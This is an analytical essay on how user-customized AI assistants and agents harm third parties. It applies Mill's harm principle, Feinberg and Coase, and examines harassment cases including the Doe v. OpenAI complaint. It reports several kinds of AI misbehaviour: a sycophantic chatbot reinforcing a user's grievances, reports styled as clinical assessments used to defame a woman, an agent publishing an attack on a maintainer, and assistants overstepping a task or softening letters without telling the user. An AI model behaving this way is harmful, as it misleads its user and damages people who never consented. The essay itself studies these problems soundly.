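# Harm to third parties from user-customized AI assistants and agents

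## How one person's settings come to affect other people

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and increasingly carries out tasks such as drafting letters, writing code, booking tables and replying to email. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are examples, and each runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Nearly all of these products let people adjust the assistant's behaviour. A customization is any such adjustment that lasts beyond a single request. It can be as small as a preference for short answers or as large as an invented character with a goal, a memory and access to an email account.

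These adjustments often affect people other than the user who makes them. A third party is someone an assistant affects who neither configured it nor gives it instructions, such as a colleague who receives an email it wrote, a neighbour it describes in a post, or the seller on the other side of a negotiation. Economists call such an effect an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the choice, who therefore tends not to consider it. Some externalities are welcome. For example, a user who makes his assistant more courteous slightly benefits everyone it writes to. Harmful externalities raise a harder question because the people harmed had no say in the choice.

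A setting is self-regarding if it affects only the user, or affects others only with their free and informed consent. It is other-regarding if it affects people who have not consented. The distinction comes from John Stuart Mill's argument about the limits of society's power over the individual. It is less clear in practice because many settings are short pieces of text that the user writes once and the software then applies everywhere.

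### What a user can change

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one request to the next. Each time a user sends a message, the product's software assembles one long text, which may include the developer's rules, the user's settings, some remembered facts, the conversation so far and finally the new message. The model generates its reply from this whole text. Most customization is extra text added to it, so one shared model can take on different characters for millions of people while its weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, stay the same. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one that the developer has assigned a higher level of authority.

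The simplest kind of setting is a standing instruction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* says that text entered in ChatGPT's custom instructions box applies immediately to all chats, including existing ones, with a limit of 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid ones. OpenAI directs programmers who want a similar effect to the system message, which comes at the start of the input and sets the terms of the conversation. Google's Gemini has a narrower version called skills, which *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks* (Tokuno, 2026) describes as reusable custom instructions. A user can call up a skill by name, but *Google replaces Gemini Gems with Skills* (Financial Express) reports that Gemini can also activate one automatically based on the description the user gave it, so an instruction can take effect at a time the user didn't choose.

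Memory differs in that the user does not have to write it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among memory's sources. A background process compiles a running summary from many conversations, and ChatGPT uses whatever seems relevant to the next reply. People's chats and inboxes contain a lot of information about other people. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the current version of this process, gives "don't bring up Stan again" as a sample preference. A person named in such a preference becomes part of someone else's settings and is unlikely ever to find out.

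A persona is the character, identity or temperament that a user or developer assigns to an assistant. ChatGPT offers ready-made personas, including Professional, Friendly, Candid and Cynical. OpenAI says the choice affects only style, not what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. Picking one presumably adds a paragraph of style instructions to the input. Users can write their own personas in SillyTavern, a free program for role-play with a model of their choice. Its *Character Design* explains that the character description is always present in the prompt, the text sent to the model. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025) distinguishes this kind of personality from personalization, which means adapting to a user's own preferences, history and context. The distinction is useful when considering third parties because personality affects how an assistant addresses them,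 while personalization affects what it knows and might disclose.

Users can also build a bot and share it with others. Character.AI is built around this kind of sharing, and it had over 20 million monthly users when Lee and Joseph studied it for *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on character.AI*. The company began bankruptcy proceedings in October 2026, though the platform was still running when the company published *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Other companies are replacing similar tools. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* announces the retirement of custom GPTs in favour of plugins, and Google is replacing its Gems with skills, which Digital Trends reported would become shareable within weeks (*Google Gemini now lets you turn repeated workflows into reusable Skills*). In each case, the maker's text becomes part of the input to a stranger's conversation. That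 stranger is not quite a third party, since she also gives the bot instructions, but anyone the bot imitates or talks about is fully one.

All of this applies to assistants that only reply. An agent is an assistant that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail or publishing, and the person who configures and runs it is the agent owner. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues (2025) define an agent more abstractly, as something that can sense its surroundings and act on them by itself in pursuit of a goal. OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own machines, keeps its character in a persona file, a plain-text document named SOUL.md. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the software copies SOUL.md into the system prompt on the first turn of a new session, together with files for operating instructions, the user's profile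 and long-term memory. Hermes, another agent, also has a SOUL.md file, and Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* says that its text goes in verbatim as the first part of the prompt. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an OpenClaw agent can edit its own files, including SOUL.md, so an owner may end up running a persona that he did not entirely write.

Tool permissions work differently from written instructions. OpenClaw has a tool policy that governs which functions the agent can use, such as editing files or running commands. An owner can also write about tools in the operating instructions, but according to OpenClaw's documentation, this section is guidance and does not control which tools exist. An instruction not to publish is only input to the model, which will probably follow it. Removing the publishing tool prevents the agent from publishing, unless it can do so through another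 tool, such as a command line. Companies now sell hosted agents with similar controls. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes shared agents that respond to messages and keep running when their users are away, within permissions that an organization sets.

Fine-tuning is the only kind of customization that changes the model's weights. The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* lists it as a method of personalization, alongside prompts and memory. A user can take a model whose developer has released the weights, such as one of Meta's Llama series, and train it further on examples of the replies they want until it produces similar ones. Because the change is in the weights, there is no instruction for anyone to read or delete.

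### Three routes to other people

The least visible way a user's settings affect other people is through what the assistant writes about them. A manager asks for an appraisal of a subordinate, a man asks for a summary of his former wife's messages, or a pupil asks for a joke about a teacher. A standing instruction to be scathing, or to take the user's side, will affect the tone or slant of all of these. The person described usually never sees the text. If she does, it appears under the user's name or no name, and she can only guess how he made it. Even if she has a link to the conversation, OpenAI hides custom instructions and the list of memory sources from people who open a shared chat. There is a decent privacy reason for this, but she could read the entire exchange without learning that the user had told the assistant to agree with him. The Future of Privacy Forum points out a further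 problem with bots that copy a real person, which is that people who talk to the bot may attribute its statements to that person.

An assistant can also message a third party directly, typically from the user's own account. Whether the recipient can know that an assistant wrote the message depends mostly on whether the user tells her. OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) recommends combining several settings to make ChatGPT "sound like you". Google also suggests a skill that matches the user's writing style, according to Droid Life's *Google Launches Skills and I'm Realizing the Huge Potential* (2026). For most mail this is a harmless convenience, but it removes the clue that an unfamiliar style would have given. Gabriel and colleagues also warn of criminal impersonation by email, deepfake video and cloned voice.

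An assistant's messages carry information as well as tone, and that information may concern someone other than the user. Berrick and Gray imagine an assistant that harms its user by including his health status in a note to a work colleague. If the note included his sister's diagnosis instead, it would harm her, even though she neither sent nor received it.

On the remaining route, the assistant acts on a person's affairs. Gabriel and colleagues describe a user who asks for a better phone contract. The assistant compares offers, authorizes the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges payment of the cancellation fees from the user's bank account. Their example involves only the user's affairs, but suppose his mother's line is on the same contract. Her phone would stop working without warning, and the phone company's records would most likely show a request from the account holder. In another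 of their examples, a lawyer tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, and it sends the brief beyond the in-house team. The client would see nothing until the leak had consequences. It is hardest for third parties to know that an assistant was involved on this route, because there may be no text to make them suspicious. Gabriel and colleagues recommend logging what agents do, which would help, but the owner would normally be the first person able to read the log.

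An agent can affect the same person by more than one of these routes. For example, it might publish an article about a woman and then, within an hour, argue with her in the comments.

### "Be blunt and never back down"

Suppose a user types these words into the custom-instructions box. In a private chat he gets curt answers, and when he objects to one, the assistant repeats it instead of apologizing. If the answer was wrong, he is the one harmed. Only he sees the answers, and he reads every word. The conversation moves at his pace, and he can delete the instruction whenever he likes. Some people clearly want this, and ChatGPT's Candid persona is a milder version of it. Few settings affect other people less, but this one still can. If he asks the stubborn assistant whether he or his brother was right in a quarrel, he may well repeat its answer to his family.

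Now the same user asks for an email to his landlord about a late repair. He wrote the instruction with himself in mind, but its wording does not limit it to him. OpenAI says that a personality chosen from its menu does not necessarily carry over into a draft email, where ChatGPT matches the tone to the request and the context, but its page on custom instructions includes no such exception. The model therefore has "be blunt and never back down" in its input when it writes to the landlord, and the draft may well open with an accusation and end with an ultimatum.

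When a user has a customized assistant draft a letter to his landlord, the settings can affect the landlord, who didn't choose them. The user can protect the landlord by reading the draft and softening or discarding it before sending. If he sends it unchanged, it is fair to treat the letter as his. This protection depends on how carefully he reads. OpenAI lists less editing time as a benefit of customization, and a user who has approved many good drafts is likely to skim the next one.

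Finally, he pastes the words into the SOUL.md of an agent that can post to a public forum. OpenClaw's guide to the file lists the default level of bluntness among the things that belong there, includes a sample rewrite that calls for strong opinions and an end to hedging, and gives a rule about maintaining professionalism at all times as an example of a bad one. It also warns owners to make sure that the tone "still fits the room" if the agent works in shared channels or public replies, which is sound advice but leaves the owner to make the adjustment.

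The instruction to stand firm, which in the chat affected only the user who had asked for it, applies in the forum to anyone who disagrees with the agent. Bau Lab describes a periodic wake-up, roughly every 30 minutes, that needs no message from the user, so the agent could answer its critics about 48 times a day, including while its owner is asleep or at work. Nobody reads a post before it appears. The owner can delete it later if he notices it, but he cannot recall the copies or undo the impression it made on readers. Something similar happened to a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library for programmers, when an agent published an attack on him.

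The wording was the same in all three cases. Moving from the chat to the email added an audience. Moving from the email to the forum removed human review, raised the speed and made the result hard to reverse. The agent's permissions and schedule caused those changes, not its temperament. An agent with the mildest persona and the same permissions could still publish a falsehood about someone without human review, while a vicious one with no tools would mostly annoy its owner. Whether bluntness affects only the owner therefore depends on what else the owner has switched on. OpenClaw, for example, keeps tone in SOUL.md and tool policy in the configuration, so an owner can make the tone sharper without ever looking at the tool policy.

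## Which settings are the user's own business

A setting's wording does not reveal whom it will affect, so a developer deciding whether to leave it alone has to ask who bears the effects and whether they have a fair complaint. The standard answer is the harm principle, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill was writing about laws and public opinion, but Gabriel and Keeling observe in *Value Alignment* (2024) that a number of commentators on AI implicitly appeal to his principle. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wants society to set broad bounds and users to choose freely within them.

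### Mill's argument

Mill holds that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to other people. By power he means legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion. If a man's choice is bad for him alone, others may warn him, argue with him and avoid his company, but they may not compel him.

Mill gives his reasons in the fourth chapter. A person cares more about his own life than almost anyone else does, and knows his own feelings and circumstances far better. Outsiders who overrule him have to rely on generalizations, which may not fit his case even when they are true. Mill gives most weight to the argument that a majority judging private conduct will probably interfere in the wrong place, because its members tend to consult their own tastes. They are often right about conduct that affects them, because then they are judging their own interests.

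On this view, a developer may warn a user that a persona built to flatter him will give him bad advice, but should not remove the persona for his own good. Mill's argument excludes children, so it is no objection to tighter settings on a child's account.

Conduct that involves other people still counts as private if it need not affect them "unless they like", and the first chapter of *On Liberty* adds that their consent must be free, voluntary and undeceived. Two friends may therefore set their assistants to trade insults in a group chat. Someone who joined the chat to arrange a football match has not consented to this, and neither has a person who enjoys the insults because she believes a friend is typing them. Either friend can end the game by asking, since nobody made a binding promise.

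When a choice affects other people's interests, society may consider interfering, but in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* Mill denies that it always should. In competition, for example, whoever wins a place in an overcrowded profession or comes top in an examination gains from the disappointment of others. The losers suffer a real loss, but they have no right to be spared it unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. A user whose assistant writes him an excellent job application does not wrong the candidate he beats, unless the assistant invents a degree for him. By the same reasoning, hard bargaining is lawful within limits that depend on honesty.

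### What counts as harm

Mill never defined harm. Many later writers use the definition given by the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* quotes. Feinberg defines harm as a setback to a person's interests that results from someone else's wrongful act or omission. A wrongful act that sets nobody back is therefore not a harm in this sense, and neither is a setback that nobody wrongfully caused.

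In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg explains that a person has an interest in something if he stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Some interests are in things that almost everyone needs whatever their aims, such as health and enough money. Others come from long-term aims, such as writing a book or raising a family. Wanting something badly is not enough to give a person an interest in it. A football fan who has placed no bet may long for his team to win, but in most cases its defeat only disappoints him.

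Feinberg applies the same reasoning to sympathy. A hit-and-run driver who injures a woman also harms her loving parents, because their own well-being depends on hers. He does not harm a kind onlooker who doesn't know her, though the onlooker may be very unhappy about it. Similarly, an agent that publishes a false story about a woman may harm her children as well, but not readers who only feel sorry for her.

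Feinberg also remarks in a note that only human beings can invade an interest, so an earthquake can ruin someone without wronging her. If the same holds for software, an agent's attack on a stranger is a harm in his sense only because of something a person did or neglected to do, such as writing the persona, granting the permissions or failing to check.

Offence differs from harm because disgust, embarrassment and irritation can be intense without damaging a person's interests. Feinberg allows the law to restrict some offensive conduct, but under a separate principle that takes into account how serious the offence is, how easily people can avoid it and how valuable the conduct is. Mill is less willing to restrict it. He accepts bans on public indecency, but sees no parity between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone who is offended that he holds it. A persona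 that swears in its owner's study offends nobody. In a company's shared channel, it may offend people who need to read the channel to do their jobs. This gives the company a good reason to have a rule about swearing in its own channel, but it is a poor reason for a developer to remove swearing everywhere.

### Four questions, in order

Mill and Feinberg together supply a test that anyone can apply to a setting:

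1. Who bears the effect? If only the user does, the setting is self-regarding and the choice is his.
2. Did the other people who bear it consent, freely and knowing what they were agreeing to? If all of them did, the choice is still his.
3. Does the effect set back a protected interest, meaning one that law or widely shared morality treats as worth defending, such as safety, privacy, reputation or livelihood? If it only annoys or disappoints, it is not a harm.
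4. Is the setback wrongful? It is if it comes about through, for example, lies, threats, fraud or a breach of confidence.

Asking who bears a setting's effects and whether they consented separates self-regarding settings from other-regarding ones. Many other-regarding settings are acceptable. Asking whether a setting sets back someone's interests, and whether it does so wrongfully, identifies the ones that are not. Answering yes to both questions still does not settle what to do. Feinberg treats preventing harm as a good reason for a prohibition, provided that the prohibition would work and that no equally effective alternative would do less damage to other values.

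The easiest case is a user who tells his assistant to insult him whenever he puts off work. Only he is affected, so there is no need to consider harm to others. If the same persona starts drafting his emails, its effect on the recipients has to be considered. The sensible remedy would be to confine the persona to his own chats, which still gives him everything he wanted.

A bot that mocks a named colleague, which a user builds and shares with the office, is a strong candidate for a limit. The colleague is affected without having agreed to it. One feeble joke might only irritate her, but a bot that ridicules her on demand to the people she works with every day threatens her standing and her ability to do her job. She is a private person, and the jokes serve no public purpose and are meant to humiliate her. Mill counts malice, and pleasure in other people's humiliation, among the vices that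 society may properly condemn.

The answer changes if he keeps the bot to himself and uses it to vent. If she never finds out and he treats her no differently, it is hard to say which of her interests has suffered. Mill allows society to act on a definite risk of damage, but the chance of a leak is too vague to count as one. By this test, the private version is the user's own business, even though it is unpleasant.

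A truthful complaint about a business is not wrongful, even if it harms the owner. Suppose a user tells his assistant to write blunt reviews, and it reports that a restaurant served him cold food and overcharged him. The owner did not consent, and she may lose customers, which could easily be a larger setback than the colleague's. But the review is accurate, other diners benefit from it, and she has no more right to be spared the loss than a losing competitor has. The review would become wrongful if the assistant added an invented case of food poisoning. It would also be wrongful to post the accurate version under forty names, because readers would believe that forty customers had complained.

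A politician does not consent to being satirized and may lose votes because of it, which is a serious setback for someone whose long-term aim is office. But people who seek power over others cannot reasonably claim a right not to look ridiculous, and voters benefit from hearing them ridiculed. Satire wrongs the politician if it turns into threats or presents invented statements as fact. Such inventions also wrong the readers who believe them, who are easy to overlook when the politician is the one complaining.

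None of these cases is decided by the size of the loss. The restaurant owner may lose her livelihood and have no claim, while the colleague has a good claim over a bad month at work. In all the cases involving other people, the result depends mostly on whether the setback is judged wrongful, and that judgement is the weakest point of the test. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, sets out an objection from the philosopher Joseph Raz. If judgements about harm depend on earlier judgements about people's rights, then a principle about harm cannot tell us what those rights are. Raz's objection seems correct as far as it goes. A reader who thinks politicians have a right to dignity will work through the same questions and conclude that the satire should be banned. The test shows people exactly where they disagree, but they need another source, such as the law of defamation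 or privacy, to settle the disagreement.

### The same problem as a sum

Economists usually approach externalities by adding up gains and losses. Let *s* be the strength of a combative setting. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, other people lose 4*s* and the user gains 10*s* − *s*²/2, so each extra unit of combativeness benefits him less than the one before.

At strength *s*, a small increase adds to the user's benefit at a rate of 10 − *s*, so he keeps raising the setting until that rate reaches zero at *s* = 10. Other people lose 4 for every unit of strength, so the combined total is highest when the user's rate of gain has fallen to 4, at *s* = 6.

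| Strength *s* | User's benefit | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

When the user raises the setting from 6 to 10, he gains 8 and everyone else loses 16. He doesn't have to be malicious to do this, because the loss is an externality. Charging him 4 per unit, or requiring him to compensate the people who lose, would lead him to choose 6 without a ban.

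The example explains why a decent user may choose a setting that is bad overall, but it is a poor guide to his rights. Suppose *s* counts the false accusations his assistant posts about a colleague, and the combined total is highest at six. Under the four-question test, the right number is zero. This is a hard constraint, because every accusation wrongs her and no amount of user preference can outweigh that.

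Now suppose the 4*s* is the disgust of neighbours who have heard how he talks to his chatbot at home. The arithmetic is the same, so he would have to come down to 6, but Mill would let him stay at 10. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* points out that utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on happiness or on the satisfaction of desires, have to count a religious person as harmed if other people's private conduct offends him. Mill's principle excludes that kind of distress.

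This is surprising, since Mill was a utilitarian himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common way of reconciling the two is to separate what makes an action right from how people should decide what to do. People who calculate case by case make mistakes, so they may produce more happiness in the long run by following a strict rule. The encyclopedia calls it a formidable challenge to derive such a strict principle this way, and notes that John Gray, who wrote a book attempting it, later repudiated the attempt. For customization, though, the argument that calculating case by case leads to mistakes is strong. A developer cannot observe anybody's 10*s* − *s*²/2, so it would have to take the user's word for the benefit and guess at the harm to people it has never heard from.

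Weighing benefits against harms still has a place. Mill says that once conduct damages other people's interests, it becomes an open question whether interference would serve the general welfare. How many unsolicited but honest messages an agent may send in a day is that kind of question, and weighing convenience against annoyance is a reasonable way to answer it. Gabriel and Keeling draw a similar boundary. They doubt that anyone knows how to balance a benefit to an assistant's user against harm to someone else, or that balancing would be right where that person has a right at stake, such as privacy.

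### Whether any setting affects only the user

The best-known objection to Mill is that hardly anything a person does affects only himself. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian lawyer, made it in 1873, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later summarized the critics' case as the claim that in an organized society no class of actions harms only the person who does them. The objection applies to many uses of customized assistants. A man who spends his evenings with a stubborn, abusive persona may become harder to live with. The user who asked his assistant about the quarrel with his brother may act on its answer.

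Mill admits that a man's follies affect his family and, to a smaller degree, everyone else. But he thinks society may act only when the man breaches a specific duty to particular people, or causes definite damage or a definite risk of it. Nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. By the same reasoning, a manager may set his assistant to agree with everything he says, but he fails in a duty to his staff if he relies on it to appraise them. They can complain about the unfair appraisals however he uses the assistant at home.

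The most useful version of the reply comes from the political theorist John Rees, who noticed in 1960 how often Mill writes about effects on other people's interests. Rees argued that Mill's line does not depend on finding actions that affect no one else. The brother in the quarrel is certainly affected if the user comes back more sure of himself, but unless the user goes on to cheat or slander him, it is difficult to name an interest that the persona has damaged.

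Critics reply that Rees has replaced one unclear word with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several theories of what is in a person's interests, including pleasure, the fulfilment of desires and a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. If dignity is on the list, the colleague may have a complaint about the private bot after all. The difficulty is real but mostly affects borderline cases. Any plausible theory would count a false accusation of theft as damaging to someone's interests, but not a curt answer in someone else's chat window.

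Effects that are tiny for each person but large in total are a more awkward problem for Mill. He thinks society can afford to bear an inconvenience that breaches no duty to the public and visibly hurts no particular individual. Gabriel and Keeling worry about this kind of harm because developers may favour users over everyone else when the damage is thinly spread. If a million people set their assistants to query every bill twice, no single user wrongs anybody, but the clerks who answer the queries will be overworked. Judging one setting at a time misses this harm, but a developer can see the total and could respond by changing the default for everyone while leaving each user free to change it back.

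### Harm that runs in both directions

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm is reciprocal. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor in the next building. Stopping the noise would help the doctor but hurt the confectioner, so Coase thought we should ask which of the two harms to avoid, not only how to restrain the person making the noise. Similarly, taking away an assistant's combative persona protects the people it writes to but deprives a user who enjoyed it.

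Coase also showed that if bargaining costs nothing, the two sides can reach the best joint outcome whichever of them has the legal right. Suppose in the numerical example that the user is entitled to *s* = 10. Lowering the setting to 6 costs him 8 and saves the others 16, so both sides are better off if they pay him between 8 and 16 to do it. If the others are instead entitled to *s* = 0, he can pay them between 24 and 42 to accept 6. The setting ends up at 6 in either case, but who pays whom depends on who has the right.

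Third parties cannot bargain with users over these settings. A landlord who receives an angry letter does not know that a setting exists, let alone what the user would accept to change it. Coase stressed that bargaining is usually costly and that the assignment of rights therefore matters. An economist following him would look for the person who can avoid the harm most easily. This will normally be the user, who can edit a line of text in seconds, or the developer, who can change the default. Occasionally it will be the recipient, who can filter out a dull newsletter with one click.

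Mill would object to treating the two losses as equal. A thief loses something when he is stopped, but his desire for the purse does not deserve the same weight as the owner's desire to keep it. Coase's argument is helpful for nuisances, where neither side has done anything wrong, but much less so for threats or defamation, where one side has.

### Whether to blame the tool or the user

Nobody expects the manufacturer of a word processor to stop users from typing threats. Some people think AI assistants should work the same way, with the courts punishing users who harm others. Mill's discussion of the sale of poisons supports this view. He warns that governments are far more likely to abuse a power to prevent crime than a power to punish it, because almost any freedom could make some crime easier. Poisons also have innocent uses, so a ban would hurt innocent buyers too.

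Mill would require a warning label on poisons and would let the law require sellers to record the buyer's name and address, the date, the quantity and the stated purpose. He rejects requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because it would put honest customers to trouble and expense. But he says it would be right to prohibit poison if people bought it only to commit murder. A sarcasm setting is like an ordinary poison, useful to many people and dangerous when a few use it. An instruction to keep finding new ways to frighten a former wife has no innocent use, so refusing it hinders no honest user.

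*On Liberty* also suggests an option between monitoring and banning. Mill thinks a man once convicted of violence while drunk may face a penalty for getting drunk again, although other people may drink as they please. Before restricting everyone, a developer could likewise restrict the accounts of users who have already harassed someone, since most people who choose any given persona will never hurt anybody with it. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* examines whether his principle permits interfering with harmless conduct to prevent some harm. The poison register suggests that it sometimes does, since innocent buyers have to sign too, but also that the burden on them should be light.

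A more basic problem with the word processor comparison is that a word processor's manufacturer has no part in composing the threat. A company that runs an assistant on its own computers supplies a system that writes every sentence on request. Its position is closer to that of a hired letter-writer, whom people would blame for writing threats to order. Punishing the user afterwards also requires the victim to find him.

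The company also has a financial interest in the settings its users choose. Mill could not decide whether a law that tolerates gambling should also tolerate people who keep gambling-houses. He was clearer about sellers of drink, whose financial interest in encouraging excess justifies the state in restricting them and requiring guarantees. The state could justifiably treat a company the same way if it relies on its most vicious characters to sell subscriptions.

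### The case for user freedom

Users have no right to wrong other people, for example by defaming them. The best argument for user freedom is that an AI company is not the right body to decide when they have done so.

The company knows very little about the user's situation. An instruction such as "don't let him forget what he did" might come from a bully or from a woman writing to the man who abused her, and the facts that distinguish the two cases are outside the conversation. Mill's warning about outsiders who misapply general rules fits well here, even though he was writing about self-regarding conduct.

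Mistakes of this kind also tend to favour the powerful. A landlord who ignores repairs would like to call a tenant's persistent letters harassment, and a company with a dangerous product will feel injured by accurate reviews. If a developer treats the criticized person's distress as a sign of harm, its assistant will soften justified complaints. Rich complainants can hire a lawyer to write a forceful letter, so the people harmed are those who had only the assistant. They may include users who write poorly in the language they need. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes personalization as a way for such users to join conversations that have excluded them.

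The developer's authority to make these judgements is also a problem. Legislators debate a law against insults in public, and judges hear appeals about it, but Gabriel and Keeling note that the principles developers train into their models are often opaque and reflect private decisions. Kirk and colleagues complain of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which feedback from typically fewer than 100 people shapes a model that hundreds of millions use. A bad judgement in a shared model is repeated in every conversation where the subject arises. Developers also have their own interests, and a firm worried about its reputation could easily describe its caution as concern for third parties. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that research focused on how the AI behaves leaves out the company's continuing discretion over the user, and asks when it is appropriate to exercise that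 discretion.

Finally, a user has reason to expect loyalty from an assistant. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2026) argues that a personalized advisor would stop being personalized if it artificially pushed beliefs or aspirations on its user. Lang is discussing advice about the user's own life, where no third party has a claim, so the argument does not justify harming other people. It does count against an assistant that weakens a user's letter without saying so. If the developer will not let the assistant write what the user asked for, the assistant should at least tell the user, so that he can write the letter himself.

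These arguments are strong against broad rules, such as bans on rudeness, one-sidedness or criticism of named people, which would each catch more honest users than dishonest ones. They are much weaker against a refusal to run the office bot that mocks a colleague, because the instructions show the target, the lack of consent and the purpose. A mistaken refusal is also easier to remedy than mistaken help. A user who is wrongly refused can usually write the words himself or use another product, including a model on his own machine, while a woman who is falsely accused cannot retrieve every copy of the accusation.

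Declining to help is also milder than the compulsion Mill feared. He insists that people have a right to avoid someone whose conduct they dislike, and a letter-writer who turns down a job does not silence the customer. But Mill also counted social pressure as a form of coercion, and if a few companies supplied nearly everyone's writing assistant and all refused the same request, their refusal would begin to resemble censorship. The reply therefore depends on users being able to switch to an assistant that will help.

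Gabriel and Keeling accept both sides of this dispute. They call an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours its user over society, for example by letting him dominate other people or by shifting burdens onto them. They also call it misaligned if it disproportionately favours society over the user, by restricting his freedom too much for a collective goal. They think an assistant should be "loyal but not too loyal". The word "disproportionately" leaves room for an assistant to take its user's side, but doesn't specify how far. They would set that limit using principles that come out of a fair public process and that people with different values can endorse.

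That would address the complaint about authority, but nobody has held such a process for most settings. In the meantime, developers write the rules, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues propose tiers that would leave style largely to the user. A developer can still respect most of the arguments for user freedom by publishing its rules, saying whom each rule protects, and leaving doubtful cases to the user and the courts.

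## Targeted harassment with a configured assistant

People have begun to describe in court more serious harassment involving AI assistants than the office bot that mocks a colleague. Harassment by former partners and acquaintances is common and long predates AI, which raises the question of what an assistant adds. Harrison Dupré reports in *AI Delusions Are Leading to Domestic Abuse, Harassment, and Stalking* that about one in five women and one in ten men experience stalking at some point in their lives.

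### What changes for the harasser

The most obvious change is that harassment takes less effort. A man who wanted to circulate a ten-page denunciation of his former girlfriend used to have to write it himself, which took an evening and some skill, and he might have calmed down before he finished. An assistant can write it in minutes, then produce versions for her employer, her parents and her oldest friend with almost no extra work from him. Responding does not get easier for her in the same way, because she still has to explain herself to each of these people.

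An assistant that only replies to the harasser's messages stops when he does, but a bot that he shares with strangers, or an agent like the one that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, can continue the harassment without him.

An assistant can also make accusations look authoritative. Most people discount an angry letter from someone's ex, but they may be less ready to dismiss the same accusations in a report with numbered sections, technical vocabulary and a score out of a hundred, especially if they do not know either person well.

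An assistant with memory can also build up an account of the victim that comes entirely from the harasser. Word processors did not do this, and this difference is the one most closely tied to customization.

### How a one-sided account builds up

Suppose a man tells his assistant that his former girlfriend lied to him about money. The assistant cannot check this, so it sympathizes and gives advice as if it were true. It may then save a note to its memory that she was dishonest. A week later he pastes in a text message from her and asks whether it is manipulative. The note is now part of the input, so the model is more likely to find manipulation in an ordinary message. The assistant can save that finding too. After a few months it may hold what looks like a detailed case history, although she has never given her side.

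The assistant's repeated agreement can be very persuasive even when it is not evidence that he is right. Suppose he starts out thinking that he and she are equally likely to have been in the wrong, and trusts the assistant to judge a quarrel correctly 80% of the time. Each time it sides with him, he should multiply the odds that he is right by 0.8/0.2, or 4. After three independent verdicts in his favour, the odds are 64 to 1, and he is more than 98% sure. But if the assistant sides with its user 95% of the time whoever is right, the correct multiplier is 0.95/0.95, or 1, and he should still be at even odds. The verdicts are not independent either, because each draws on a memory shaped by the earlier ones.

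His mistake here is overestimating the assistant's impartiality. Chandra and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in their title, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree with him. An ideal Bayesian always updates his beliefs correctly on the evidence.

A model that is agreeable by default will largely take a user's side once it has enough of his history, though a standing instruction to do so can make this worse. In one case Harrison Dupré describes, a man began using ChatGPT as a therapist when he began having relationship problems in mid-2024. His fiancée said he spent hours a day telling it things she had said and done, then sent her screenshots in which it diagnosed her with personality disorders. He would ask her why it would say such things if they were not true. She said he later became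 violent, moved away and began posting accusations about her several times a day, along with intimate images and the names of her children.

Alan Underwood, a psychologist at the United Kingdom's National Stalking Clinic, told Harrison Dupré that chatbots offer an outlet with "very little risk of rejection or challenge". A friend who keeps hearing the same complaint about someone will usually change the subject or ask for that person's side.

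A user can harass someone without meaning any harm. Another woman in Harrison Dupré's article came to believe, with ChatGPT's support, that she had a divine bond with a couple she barely knew. She flooded them with messages. When they did not respond, ChatGPT gave her a flattering explanation.

### Doe v. OpenAI

The fullest account of such a case comes from a lawsuit that a San Francisco woman, under the name Jane Doe, brought against OpenAI and its chief executive on 9 April 2026. Her lawyers' *Complaint* (Edelson PC, 2026) sets out her allegations. She did not have her former boyfriend's chat logs at the time, so she relied on documents and emails he had sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, and the changes she saw in him.

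According to the complaint, the man was a 53-year-old entrepreneur whose heavy use of GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, convinced him that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. After Doe ended their relationship, he used ChatGPT to analyse the break-up. In July 2025 she urged him to see a mental health professional. He replied by email that ChatGPT now scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He wrote that it used to tell him he was metabolically broken, but that this had changed after "thousands of hours of consistent, reproducible input". He offered this as proof that he was right, but ChatGPT's answers could equally have changed because he kept repeating his claims.

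Doe alleges that ChatGPT then generated dozens of reports about her, styled as clinical assessments. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Another rated her on twelve dimensions, including truthfulness. Several used an invented citation style that alluded to the American Psychological Association. She says he sent these reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. Her later message to OpenAI mentioned a score of 31.2 out of 120, which is also 26%. By her account, the scores were based only on his accusations, though repeating the same figure across documents makes it look like a measurement.

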